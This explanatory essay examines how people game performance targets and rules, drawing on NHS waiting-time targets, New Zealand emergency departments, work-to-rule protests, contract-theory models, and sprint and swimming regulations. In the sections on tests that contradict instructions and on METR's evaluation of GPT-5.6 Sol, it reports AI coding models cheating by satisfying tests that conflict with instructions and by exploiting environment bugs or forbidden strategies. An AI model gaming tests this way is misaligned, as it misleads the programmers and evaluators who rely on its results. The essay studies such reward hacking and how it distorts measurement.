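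It is harder to tell misunderstanding from evasion in an organisation's records. Bevan and Hood report that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that nine NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, and in others somebody seemed to have manipulated the figures deliberately. A separate body, the Audit Commission, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

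The direction of the errors gives some indication of whether staff misunderstood the rules or manipulated the figures. Staff who misunderstand when a wait begins should sometimes make their own hospital look worse. If nearly all the errors make the hospital look better, and the misrecorded waits cluster just within a target, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. The difference matters because a clearer definition would help the junior staff who had learned the wrong procedure, but would only tell a manipulator which cases to avoid.

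### England's four-hour clock

In 2000 the British government announced that patients in England's emergency departments should not wait more than four hours. The measure covered the whole visit, from arrival until the patient went home, moved to another hospital or entered a ward. From 2001 the Department of Health also published star ratings, which reduced each trust's performance on about 50 targets to a single score. Managers of trusts with poor ratings risked public embarrassment and losing their jobs.

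According to Bevan and Hood, the recorded share of patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. It fell even as more people used the departments, and the National Audit Office found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Starting the clock when an ambulance crew hands over a patient works only if nobody has a reason to delay the handover. Patients who come by ambulance normally enter the department within minutes, but some hospitals made them wait in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. The patients' total wait was no shorter, and the ambulances could not answer other calls. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of a death in such circumstances.

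They document four other responses:

- Departures from the department peaked at the four-hour mark.
- Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when somebody was measuring their performance.
- Hospitals cancelled operations scheduled for that period.
- Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a separate target that patients should not wait more than 12 hours for a bed.

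Some of these are clearer examples of gaming than others. Patients who come while extra staff are on duty do get faster treatment, although the government wanted that in every week of the year. A peak at four hours might mean that staff falsified the times, or that they worked faster as the deadline approached. The four-hour peak was also much less pronounced than a similar one in ambulance response times, where a third of trusts appeared to have "corrected" times to bring them under an eight-minute target.

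In 2004/05, trusts reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, and those who had waited in an ambulance might reasonably have counted that time. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients had noticed an improvement, but a smaller one than the target required.

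### Why two studies disagreed

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a much more favourable verdict. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England and found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for effort substitution, where staff neglect work that nobody measures, and gaming, which they define as making measured performance look better when it is not. They found no evidence of any of the harmful effects that others had suggested.

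Differences in definition explain only a little of this. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" for both kinds of harm, but Kelman and Friedman looked for both and found neither.

The kind of evidence each paper used matters more. Bevan and Hood drew on inspections, audits, surveys of doctors and press reports, which can establish that a practice occurred in particular hospitals. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across the whole country, where a practice confined to a minority of hospitals may be hard to see. Suppose a tenth of hospitals each held a tenth of their patients in ambulances for 40 minutes. Averaged over all patients in England, the delay would be 24 seconds. If the hospital's record starts at handover, it does not include the delay.

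Neither study rules out the other's main claim. Bevan and Hood admit that nobody had systematically audited the figures, a gap they call the "audit hole", so they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. They describe the evidence of gaming that emerged as largely haphazard. Bevan (2009) later defended the targets in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, arguing that they had produced real improvements in care.

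*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) gives better evidence of what the target did to patients. It uses hospital records from 2011 to 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

The records show a very large spike in departures at four hours. Gruber and colleagues estimated the distribution of waits without the target and used the difference to identify how many patients the target had affected. They then compared the outcomes of patients around the spike with the outcomes expected from the rest of the distribution. This method works only if the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like those they did not. The researchers found no difference between the two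 groups in the characteristics they could observe.

On this estimate, the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 8 per cent (Gruber and colleagues revised the figure to 21 minutes in 2019). It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to wards. The extra patients used so few resources that many of the admissions seem to have been made only to end the recorded wait. The extra admissions still helped to raise the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Even so, affected patients were 14 per cent less likely to die within 30 days.

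Gruber and colleagues think that shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved these lives. When wards were crowded, the target's effect on admissions was different, but its effect on waits was much the same and the reduction in deaths did not change. The effect on waits and the reduction in deaths both varied with the severity of patients' conditions, while the effect on admissions did not.

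An unnecessary admission that stops the clock is gaming as defined at the start, but the target that encouraged it also seems to have saved lives. Counting a metric's loopholes is therefore a poor way to decide whether it is worth having, because the people who use them may also be responding as its designers hoped.

### Gaming that came after the improvement

In 2009, New Zealand introduced a similar target, which required hospitals to deal with 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed four hospitals from 2007 to 2012, combining recorded lengths of stay with 68 interviews. The interviewers did not ask about gaming, so anyone who mentioned it did so unprompted.

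One of their tests uses only patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes. If staff record times accurately, about 10 per cent of these stays should be exactly 360 minutes, the last value that meets the target. At one hospital the share reached 24 per cent in 2011. The excess appeared only after the target was introduced, except at one hospital that had set its own six-hour target a year early. Busy staff who fill in records afterwards do tend to choose round numbers, but that habit would probably have produced an excess before the target too.

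Another test measures the height of the spike at six hours. Write a for the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the deadline, b for the percentage in the 15 minutes before that, and c for the percentage in the 15 minutes after the deadline. Then

height of spike = a − (b + c) / 2.

If the percentages are 9, 4 and 2, the spike's height is 6. In 2009, three of the four hospitals had no noticeable spike, and the fourth had a small one. By 2012, the height was about 4 at three of them and more than 8 at the other.

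Tenbensel and colleagues look for motive, opportunity and means, as criminal investigators do. All four hospitals had the opportunity because nobody independently checked their times. The means often came later, when hospitals opened or enlarged short-stay units and staff could move patients there who were about to miss the deadline. The hospitals with the most gaming had different motives and ways of working, but the researchers traced the gaming at each one more to senior managers' strategies than to the attitudes of front-line staff.

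*New Zealand's emergency department target*, a related study of four hospitals, compares the reported length of stay with a total that includes time in short-stay units. Both fell at first, which was a real improvement. After 2010 the reported figure kept falling while the total did not, mostly because hospitals made more use of these units. Whether a study found a successful target or mainly gaming would therefore depend on which period it covered.

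This conclusion itself relies on an unwritten rule about what a short-stay unit is for. A patient with a head injury may need several hours of observation, and a quiet bed is a better place for it than a crowded emergency department. Tenbensel and colleagues also count it as gaming when a hospital sends patients straight to such a unit and records them as very short emergency stays. They accept that the transfer is a legitimate clinical practice, but argue that these patients should not have counted towards the target because emergency staff never cared for them.

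### Does stating the rule help?

English officials eventually wrote down when an ambulance patient's wait begins. By May 2016, according to a minister's answer in UKPOL's *Baroness Walmsley* (2016), the clock started at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrived, whichever was earlier. If an ambulance arrived at noon and the patient left the department at 4.30 pm, the recorded wait would be at least 4 hours 15 minutes, however late the handover.

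| When the clock starts | Handover at 12.05 | Handover at 12.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At handover | 4 hours 25 minutes, late | 3 hours 45 minutes, on time |
| At handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier | 4 hours 25 minutes, late | 4 hours 15 minutes, late |

The patient waits four and a half hours in every case. Under the second rule, a hospital can hide at most 15 minutes of the wait, so it has much less to gain from keeping somebody in an ambulance.

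Ambulances continued to queue, however. Hospitals are supposed to complete handovers within 15 minutes. According to *Hospital Handovers*, by the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE), an average of 190,000 handovers a month, about half of the total, have missed this standard since April 2018. Since delaying a handover no longer hides a long wait, most of this queueing probably has other causes, such as a lack of beds. That also casts some doubt on the earlier queues as evidence of gaming. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that ambulance services lost 606,000 hours to handover problems in 2015–16, equivalent to about 69 ambulances standing idle day and night for a year, but adds that the four-hour target did not cause all of the delays.

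The standard for handovers also needs a clock, which under the NHS contract starts when the ambulance stops in the unloading bay and the crew puts on the handbrake and presses a button. The unstated assumption is that the bay has room. An ambulance that can't get into the bay could wait for half an hour before its 15 minutes began. In guidance for a winter incentive scheme, NHS England (2023) therefore added that stopping in the queue for the bay also starts the clock. Services could instead use the time when the ambulance's location showed that it had reached the hospital, and could take the earlier time if they had both. NHS England (2025) still expands on the contract's definitions, which it says do not cover every situation and can lead to variation between services.

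Officials also had to define when the wait ends. Under NHS England and NHS Improvement's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019), a patient on a trolley in a corridor is still waiting, and so is one who leaves the department for an X-ray and comes back to wait for a bed. Admission to an observation ward stops the clock only if the patient's experience there would be similar to that on an ordinary ward. The document lists what patients could reasonably expect, including privacy, washing facilities, hot meals, somewhere to lock up belongings, and no public passage through the area.

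NHS England and NHS Improvement describe this list as a minimum, not as exhaustive. If it leaves doubt, local managers must seek outside advice and involve patients' representatives. The rule contains several pages of definitions that a clerk could apply, but it ends by requiring a judgement about its purpose, much as Fuller would have predicted. The managers who make that judgement have figures that depend on it.

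More precise wording may even help people who are looking for gaps. Bevan and Hood argue that fully specifying the targets and how officials will measure them "almost invites" gaming. They would leave some uncertainty about the monitoring and publish the details afterwards. They compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not whether a particular camera is working or exactly what speed will trigger it. They also recommend proper audits of the data and unannounced visits, because staff who are distressed by what is happening may tell a visitor things that would not appear in any statistic.

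Uncertainty about monitoring is different from uncertainty about the rule. A driver who doesn't know whether a speed camera is on still knows the speed limit, but a hospital that wants to comply cannot do so until it is told whether corridors count as wards.

Clearer wording can't help much if the target leaves out something important. At one large hospital, managers met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Defining a new appointment more exactly would not have prevented this. The hospital would have needed another target for follow-ups, or managers who considered those patients part of the job even without a target.

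### Tests that contradict the instructions

In a hospital, researchers usually have to infer from spikes in the data and from surveys that somebody has defeated the purpose of a rule. Tests of AI programs that write software can make this unmistakable. A programmer typically describes what the software should do and supplies automatic tests to check it. The software gets the same passing result whether it does what the description asks or something else that happens to satisfy the tests.

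*ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while one test requires 2 and 2 to make 5. Software can pass that test only by violating the instructions, so the honest score is zero and every point above that comes from a violation.

The leading AI models frequently cheated on such tasks, and stronger models generally did so more often. This fits the earlier illustration, in which a more able agent found a loophole that a clumsy one would have missed. Stronger models are presumably also better at working out what the programmer meant, so the result casts doubt on the hope that better understanding will be enough to prevent cheating.

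A model that passes a test that conflicts with the description may still be acting in good faith. Programmers sometimes change their minds and update the tests but not the description, so the model might take the test as the latest statement of what they want. Whether that is reasonable depends on a convention about which of the two has priority. If the instructions say that the description has priority, and that the model should stop and report any conflict, the model no longer has this excuse. Giving a model the same tasks with and without that statement would help to show how many of its violations came from misunderstanding. A model that had misread the programmer's wishes should stop once it knows them, while one that was trying to pass regardless of those wishes might carry on.

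### Three readings of one model

In some tests, the unwritten rule affects the measurement itself. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. A model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that it can run for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

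The measure relies on the assumption that models complete tasks without cheating. METR (2026) had difficulty with this assumption when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up.

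Some invented results show how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length.

| Time a skilled person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70 per cent at 4 hours to 40 per cent at 16, so the 50 per cent horizon is about 10 hours. If the testers discard attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 67 per cent at 16 hours and 25 per cent at 64, so the horizon is about 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 70 per cent, so the horizon is longer than the longest task.

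METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same pattern.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, partly because it has so few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. Discarding attempts reduces the data further, and it left METR with none for several of the most informative long tasks.

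The best way to score an attempt that involved cheating depends on what the number is for. An employer wants the job done, so a result obtained by cheating is worth no more than a failure, and METR's usual method is right for that purpose. Measuring what a model is capable of is harder, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure may then understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with something it never demonstrated.

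Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those attempts as on others of the same length. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, the discarded attempts are mostly ones they would have failed, and the remaining success rate is too high. Schools in Texas got a similar benefit when they left their weakest pupils out of the state's test.

METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two laboratories could give the same tasks to the same model and get different horizons because only one of them spelled out what it would not allow. METR concluded overall that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

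## How unwritten rules hold, break and get written down

Many family doctors took advance bookings until the 48-hour target, which did not require such bookings, gave them a reason to stop. Unwritten rules like this one often last for years, although people could break them at any time. People keep them partly out of habit and conscience, but also because they expect to go on dealing with each other and could lose something by breaking them.

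### Promises that no court would enforce

Suppose an employer has an understanding with her staff. They do careful work that her formal metrics miss, and every December she pays them a bonus that their contracts don't mention. Keeping to this is worth 3 a year to her. If she accepts the careful work and then withholds the bonus, she makes 5 that year, but the staff never trust her again and she makes F in every later year. (The numbers are an illustration.)

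Her choice depends on how much she cares about the future. Let d, her discount factor, be what 1 due next year is worth to her now. She does at least as well by keeping her word if

3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d × F / (1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 2 / (5 − F).

If she would have to close once the staff stopped trusting her, F is 0 and d must be at least 0.4. If she could carry on by paying everyone according to a formal metric, F might be 2, and d must be at least 0.67. An employer with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep her word in the first case and break it in the second. The staff can foresee this, so in the second case they won't do the careful work. A better formal metric can therefore destroy the understanding it was meant to support, because it gives the employer something to fall back on.

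This is a simplified version of a model by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, which they published as a journal article in 1994. A worker makes a contribution that he and the firm can both see but could not prove in court. They can prove a second, formal measure. It is right on average, but on some days effort raises it much more than it raises the real contribution, and on other days much less. Write v for the variance of this ratio. The firm can offer a bonus on the formal measure, which a court will enforce, and a bonus b on the contribution itself, which is only a promise. It will keep the promise if

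yearly profit with the promise − yearly profit after breaking it ≥ r × b,

where r is the interest rate at which the firm discounts the future. The employer's condition above is the same one with a bonus of 2.

The table uses their formulas and the numbers used for one of their graphs, with an interest rate of 8 per cent. The worker's contribution is worth 100, and a promised bonus of 100 would lead the worker to put in the ideal effort.

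| Formal measure | Largest promise the firm will keep | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69 | 5.6 |
| v = 6 | 72 | 5.8 |
| v = 3.2 | 74 | 5.9 |
| v = 2 | 56 | 5.3 |
| v = 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| v = 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Perfect (v = 0) | 0 | 6.3 |

A crude formal measure makes the relationship slightly more profitable, but the firm could not survive on it alone, so it would still have to close if it broke its promise. Once v falls just below 3.2, the firm could survive on the measure alone. Each further improvement reduces what the firm would lose by breaking its promise, so the worker can trust the firm with less. Reducing v from 3.2 to 1 makes the measure much better but halves the profit. At any v between roughly 0.1 and 2.3, the firm would make more with no formal measure.

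This result depends on the worker never trusting the firm again and on the firm being unable to discard the formal measure. In some cases, the two kinds of bonus work only together, as they would with an interest rate of 9 per cent and a v of 4.

Baker and colleagues support the model with examples from business, including Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. About half of a worker's pay there came from a piece rate, and the other half was a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses totaled about twice the company's after-tax net income, so managers could have gained a lot by withholding them once. Baker and colleagues think the managers kept paying them because the piece rate helped make workers so productive that keeping their trust was worth more than the savings.

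IBM moved in the other direction. It had long promised its staff employment for life but abandoned the policy as its prospects declined. In the illustration, if the value of the understanding falls from 3 a year to 1, while the bonus stays at 2 and F at 0, the discount factor the employer needs rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Both stories fit the model, but economists can usually find companies that fit a model if they look for them, and IBM's managers had other reasons to cut jobs.

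### Working to rule

Staff can also stop keeping their side of an unwritten understanding. In a work-to-rule, employees come to work and do what the rule book requires, expecting this to cause chaos.

The English Court of Appeal considered one such protest in 1972, in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*. Unions had told railway employees to work to rule. To bring the railway to a halt, the employees gave some requirements an unreasonably literal reading, such as making sure that the engine was in order, and ignored others, including a duty to make every effort to prevent avoidable delay. The engine check was meant to keep trains running safely, so using it to stop them was a loophole in the same sense as the hospitals' queues of ambulances.

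Recent protests illustrate how much a railway relies on cooperation. In May 2026, guards on suburban trains in Mumbai spent 15 to 20 minutes of the evening rush hour following rules they normally ignored. They kept trains to 5 kilometres per hour or less when entering stations and refused to signal departure while passengers hung from the doors. According to Hindustan Times' *15-minute stir by guards disrupts evening rush hour local services*, three trains were cancelled and several others ran 20 to 25 minutes late.

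In South Korea, railway workers stopped driving faster to make up lost time, followed their manuals exactly when answering complaints and refused overtime. On the first day, 235 subway trains in Seoul ran at least 20 minutes late, according to The Korea Times' *Unionized rail workers launch work-to-rule campaign, 4 train services canceled* (2026). The union argued that any delays would prove the railway had too few staff.

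These figures probably overstate what the unwritten rules are worth on an ordinary day. Protesters choose the busiest hour and the most disruptive rules to follow, and on a crowded line one late train delays the next. The Korean workers also refused overtime, so they withdrew labour as well as goodwill.

Some unwritten rules don't deserve to survive. In 2018, train crews at a depot in Kyiv began to obey safety instructions they had usually ignored, and refused to take out engines in poor mechanical condition. A reporter who visited six months later for openDemocracy's *Why work-to-rule is a mobilising act on Ukraine’s railways* rode in a cab where the windscreen wipers barely moved and the outer door didn't close properly. The unwritten rule at the depot had been that crews would drive unsafe trains. This kept freight moving, so anyone who judged the railway by the tonnage it carried would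 have thought it was in better shape than it was.

A new written rule set off the protest in Mumbai. After two trains overshot their stopping points, the railway ordered guards to ring a bell to the driver before every stop, and to apply the brakes themselves if he didn't respond and came in too fast. The guards complained that nobody had consulted them, and pointed out that trains still overshot on a neighbouring railway with a similar practice, according to The Indian Express' *Why did Mumbai’s train guards go on a ‘work-to-rule’ strike*. For half an hour, managers lost the guards' cooperation, which the timetable depended on.

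In the employer's example, a short protest is a milder penalty than a permanent loss of trust. If her staff withdrew their cooperation for one year and then forgave her, she would need a discount factor of 0.67 to keep her word, even with F at 0. Workers may still prefer a short protest, because a permanent breakdown would hurt them too.

The judges in the 1972 case dealt with the problem by stating a broad standard. Lord Denning held that an employee who deliberately sets out to disrupt his employer's business breaks his contract, even if the steps he takes would not normally break it. Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810*, a note by a law firm that acts for trade unions, complains that this has hamstrung unions, because they must go through an onerous balloting procedure before a work-to-rule. Such a standard covers every literal reading an employee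 might think of, but it requires a court to decide what the employee intended.

### Why people repeat old mistakes

California once required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and some riders strapped the helmets to their arms. At Lincoln Electric, managers put counters on the typewriters and paid typists by the keystroke. One typist ate lunch at her desk with one hand and used the other to hit the most convenient key as fast as she could. Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, tell both stories and ask why employers and legislators keep making mistakes that others have already made.

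When a rule works, people can lose sight of the reason for it. If a contract prevents some form of cheating, nobody sees the cheating, and newcomers may conclude that the precaution is unnecessary.

In their model, each employer chooses between a cheap contract and a tight one that costs more but prevents cheating. She doesn't know whether cheating is possible in her line of business. Before choosing, she watches one other workplace, where she can see whether people cheat but can't see their contracts. If she sees cheating, she knows it is possible and chooses the tight contract. If she sees none, either cheating is impossible or a tight contract prevented it.

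Suppose a cheap contract brings an employer 16 if cheating is impossible and nothing if it is possible, while a tight one always brings in 12. (These numbers are illustrative and satisfy the model's assumptions.) The cheap contract is the better choice if she is more than 75 per cent sure that cheating is impossible. She starts out 65 per cent sure, and she knows that if cheating is possible, half of all employers have tight contracts. After seeing one honest workplace, she should be 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5), or 79 per cent, sure, so she chooses the cheap contract.

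Everyone in the model reasons correctly from what they see. If cheating is possible, half of the next group of employers see it and choose tight contracts. The other half see honest workers and choose cheap contracts that leave a loophole, so the mix of contracts stays the same. An employer who watches only her predecessor's firm will always do the opposite of what her predecessor did.

The share of employers with a loophole falls slowly as each employer watches more workplaces. In the steady state, that share x satisfies x = (1 − x)^k, where k is the number of workplaces each employer watches. If each watches 10, about one in six has a loophole, and if each watches 100, about one in thirty does. The share cannot reach zero, because then there would be no cheating for newcomers to see.

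Jehiel and Newman call another possible outcome bureaucratic. Every employer uses the tight contract, so nobody sees cheating and nobody can find out whether the precaution is needed. In the illustration, this outcome brings in 12 whether or not cheating is possible. The outcome with loopholes brings in 12.5 on average, because employers save money if cheating is impossible, and if it is possible, those who are cheated warn the rest.

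Memory of earlier periods can also keep the share of cheap contracts from swinging. Suppose employers start out at least 75 per cent sure that cheating is impossible, and each watches two workplaces that are operating now. If half of all workplaces have cheap contracts at first, the share in the next five periods will be 25, 56, 19, 65 and then 12 per cent. The swings grow until almost all employers loosen their contracts together and then tighten them together. If each employer instead takes one of her two observations from an earlier period, the share settles at about 38 per cent.

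When there are several ways to cheat, contracts can also become more complicated over time. An employer who sees one kind of cheating adds a clause against it. A second kind then appears, and her successor adds another clause. The longest contract stops all the cheating, so the next employer never learns about it and may go back to the shortest contract. According to a summary of a talk by Newman at the Tinbergen Institute (2009), contracts grow until they are very costly and cheating seems very unlikely, and then employers replace them with simple ones that have loopholes.

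In the simplest version of the model, it helps employers to read each other's contracts, since a tight contract shows that somebody once needed it. But contracts list their provisions without explaining them. A clause that forbids staff to gather in the coffee room might be there to stop idle chat, or because there is asbestos in the ceiling. A simple precaution could be to record beside each clause the incident that led to it.

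The model comes from a preliminary draft, and there is little direct evidence for its cycles. *Learning in Standard Form Contracts* (Dari‐Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, 2024) followed a large sample of consumer contracts for seven years and found that sellers were more likely to revise terms that gave them a chance to learn. A warranty is one such term, because buyers complain when the product fails. This supports the idea that people revise rules when they get evidence about them, but not the claim that they later forget what they learned.

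Experience does not seem to keep even expert drafters from leaving loopholes. In 2016 the clothing company J. Crew used a loophole in a complex debt contract to move $250 million of collateral out of its lenders' reach. In *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, Badawi uses a computer model in which contracts evolve from earlier ones, and finds that loopholes arise as a by-product of learning. As the parties gain experience, they gradually allow more activity, and eventually they allow something they should not have.

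Jehiel and Newman's model leaves out future dealings and learning among workers, both of which matter in most workplaces. Each worker in the model works for one period, so he has no future dealings to protect and cheats whenever he gains by it. Where people do have such dealings, they may leave a loophole unused for years. The model also assumes that workers know from the start what is possible and that only employers learn from each other. Real employees learn from colleagues too, and once one typist has found the convenient key, the others can copy her within a week.

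### How a sprint got its rules

The 100 metres, which vasco offered as a metric that nobody can game, is hard to game in large part because officials added rules after things went wrong.

| Subject | The problem | The rule now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | A following wind lowers times | A time counts as a record only if the following wind averages no more than 2.0 metres per second |
| False starts | Runners guess when the gun will fire | One false start puts a runner out, and a reaction faster than 0.100 seconds counts as one |
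| Timing | Timekeepers react late to the gun, so hand-timed results look too fast | Records require automatic timing, to a hundredth of a second |
| Shoes | Unusual spikes, and later thick soles that return energy | The sole may be at most 20 millimetres thick, with no more than 11 spikes |
| Drugs | Stimulants, and later steroids | Leading athletes name an hour each day when testers can find them, and three failures in 12 months are an offence |

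The wind limit applies to records but not to medals. Everyone in a race has much the same wind, so it hardly affects who wins, but it matters when officials compare races on different days. A tailwind right at the limit of 2.0 metres per second takes about a tenth of a second off a top male sprinter's time. Officials do not adjust times for this, but they will not accept a time as a record if the tailwind was over the limit, even at 2.1.

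The wind limit also depends on a working gauge. When Florence Griffith-Joyner ran 10.49 seconds in Indianapolis in 1988, the gauge beside the track showed no wind. At about the same time, the triple jump gauge in the same stadium showed more than 4 metres per second. Many statisticians think the first gauge had failed, but officials accepted the time as a world record, and it stood for decades.

The false-start rule has itself created an opening for gaming. Until 2003, each runner could make one false start without being disqualified. After that, the first false start brought only a warning to the whole field, and anyone who made the next one was out. A slow starter could then jump the gun on purpose to make the fast starters cautious. Since 2010, runners have been disqualified for a single false start, which removed the trick but made the penalty for an honest error severe. Officials disqualified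 Usain Bolt from the final of the 2011 World Championships, and in 2022 they disqualified the hurdler Devon Allen because sensors timed his reaction at 0.099 seconds.

Automatic timing corrected an error that was mostly nobody's fault. Timekeepers start the watch late because they wait to see the smoke from the gun, but they stop it nearly on time because they can see the runners coming. Hand times are therefore about 0.24 seconds too fast on average, a bigger difference than the strongest legal tailwind makes. Since 1977 the sport has accepted only automatic times for sprint records.

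Shoe manufacturers have usually introduced new designs first, and officials have then reacted to them. In 1968 John Carlos ran 200 metres in 19.92 seconds in shoes that had dozens of tiny spikes instead of a few long ones, and officials refused to recognise the time as a record. Officials set the present limits on soles in 2020, after distance runners had improved greatly in shoes with thick foam and a stiff plate.

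Drug testing began at competitions, so its dates were predictable, like those of the American air monitors that ran every sixth day. An athlete could stop taking a drug in time to pass. Testers now also turn up unannounced during the rest of the year, so athletes have to say where they will be. This burdens honest athletes too, since someone who has never doped can be banned for missing three tests.

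### Gaming or progress?

In February 2008 Speedo introduced a swimsuit with panels of polyurethane, a water-repellent plastic, that squeezed the body into a smoother shape. Swimmers wearing it soon broke many records. Rival companies responded with suits made almost entirely of such materials, and at the 2009 World Championships in Rome swimmers set 43 world records in eight days.

Swimming already had a broad rule against devices that could aid a swimmer's speed, buoyancy or endurance, but officials had approved the suits anyway. From January 2010 they replaced their judgement with precise limits. Suits had to be made of textile, and could reach from the waist to the knee for men and from the shoulders to the knee for women. The records from 2008 and 2009 still stood, so later swimmers had to compete against times set in suits that were now banned.

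Whether the suits were gaming depends on what people wanted the times to measure. The suits were progress if the goal is for people to move through water as fast as possible, but a problem if it is to find out who swims best, because some swimmers had better suits than others and the suits probably helped some body shapes more. In Rome, Paul Biedermann beat Michael Phelps over 200 metres in a newer type of suit than Phelps wore, and acknowledged that it had helped him.

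Sports have accepted some new techniques and restricted others, so the line between progress and gaming is not simply the line between technique and equipment. When Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump in 1968 by going over the bar backwards, officials accepted the method and almost everyone copied it. Twenty years later, David Berkoff swam much of his backstroke races under water, kicking like a dolphin, because it was faster than swimming on the surface. He used no equipment and had trained hard to do it. Officials soon limited how far backstroke swimmers could stay under water, because they wanted a contest in backstroke. The limit is now 15 metres.

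Running shoes are harder to classify because, as godelski pointed out, the same design can make a runner safer and faster. With a limit of 20 millimetres, runners know in advance what is allowed and an official can check their shoes with a ruler before the race, even though the limit does not settle where protection ends and assistance begins.

### Rules, standards and secrecy

A precise rule is easy to apply and gives people fair warning. Its drawbacks appear in borderline cases, as when a thousandth of a second ended Allen's race, and in cases the rule doesn't mention.

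A broad standard that somebody applies afterwards has fewer gaps. Baker and colleagues also model one of these. The firm bases a bonus on a formal measure, then sees how far the measure was distorted that day and adjusts the bonus to compensate. If this worked perfectly, the worker would have no reason to game the measure. But the adjustment is another promise that no court will enforce. The firm is most tempted to break it when the measure has responded weakly to good work, because it then owes the worker the largest addition. In the model's best arrangement, the firm sets the guaranteed part of the bonus a little too high so that it has less to add at its discretion, but some gaming remains on days when the formal measure is easy to raise.

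Standards also depend on whoever applies them. The swimming officials had the power to reject the suits in 2008 but did not use it. An athlete or employee who wants to comply may have to guess what a judge will think later.

Another remedy is to keep the rule precise but leave people uncertain about which measure will count. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an employer who wants effort on two tasks and an employee who alone knows which one he finds easier. If the pay formula is public and adds up the two results with fixed weights, the employee will favour the easier task too heavily. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the work is done.

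Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between reading, where each hour adds 1 mark, and mathematics, where each adds 0.9. If her pay depends on the total, she will spend all ten hours on reading and earn 10. If a coin toss decides afterwards which subject counts, ten hours of reading will earn her either 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. Five hours on each will earn her 5 or 4.5, for an average of 4.75. A teacher who dislikes risk will give up a quarter of a mark on average to avoid the chance of earning nothing, but one who doesn't mind risk will still teach only reading.

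Secrecy costs the employer money even when it works. If luck affects each test separately, paying an employee on one test instead of the average of two doubles the variance that luck adds to her pay, and she will want a higher salary to accept the added risk. Ederer and colleagues show that some public formula is always better if the employee has no private knowledge about the tasks, if she hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need a balance between the tasks. The random formula is better when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when she strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on the results.

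The magazine *U.S. News* ranked American law schools using a formula with published weights, and some schools exploited it. Some cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The magazine later signalled that it would be less open about its methods.

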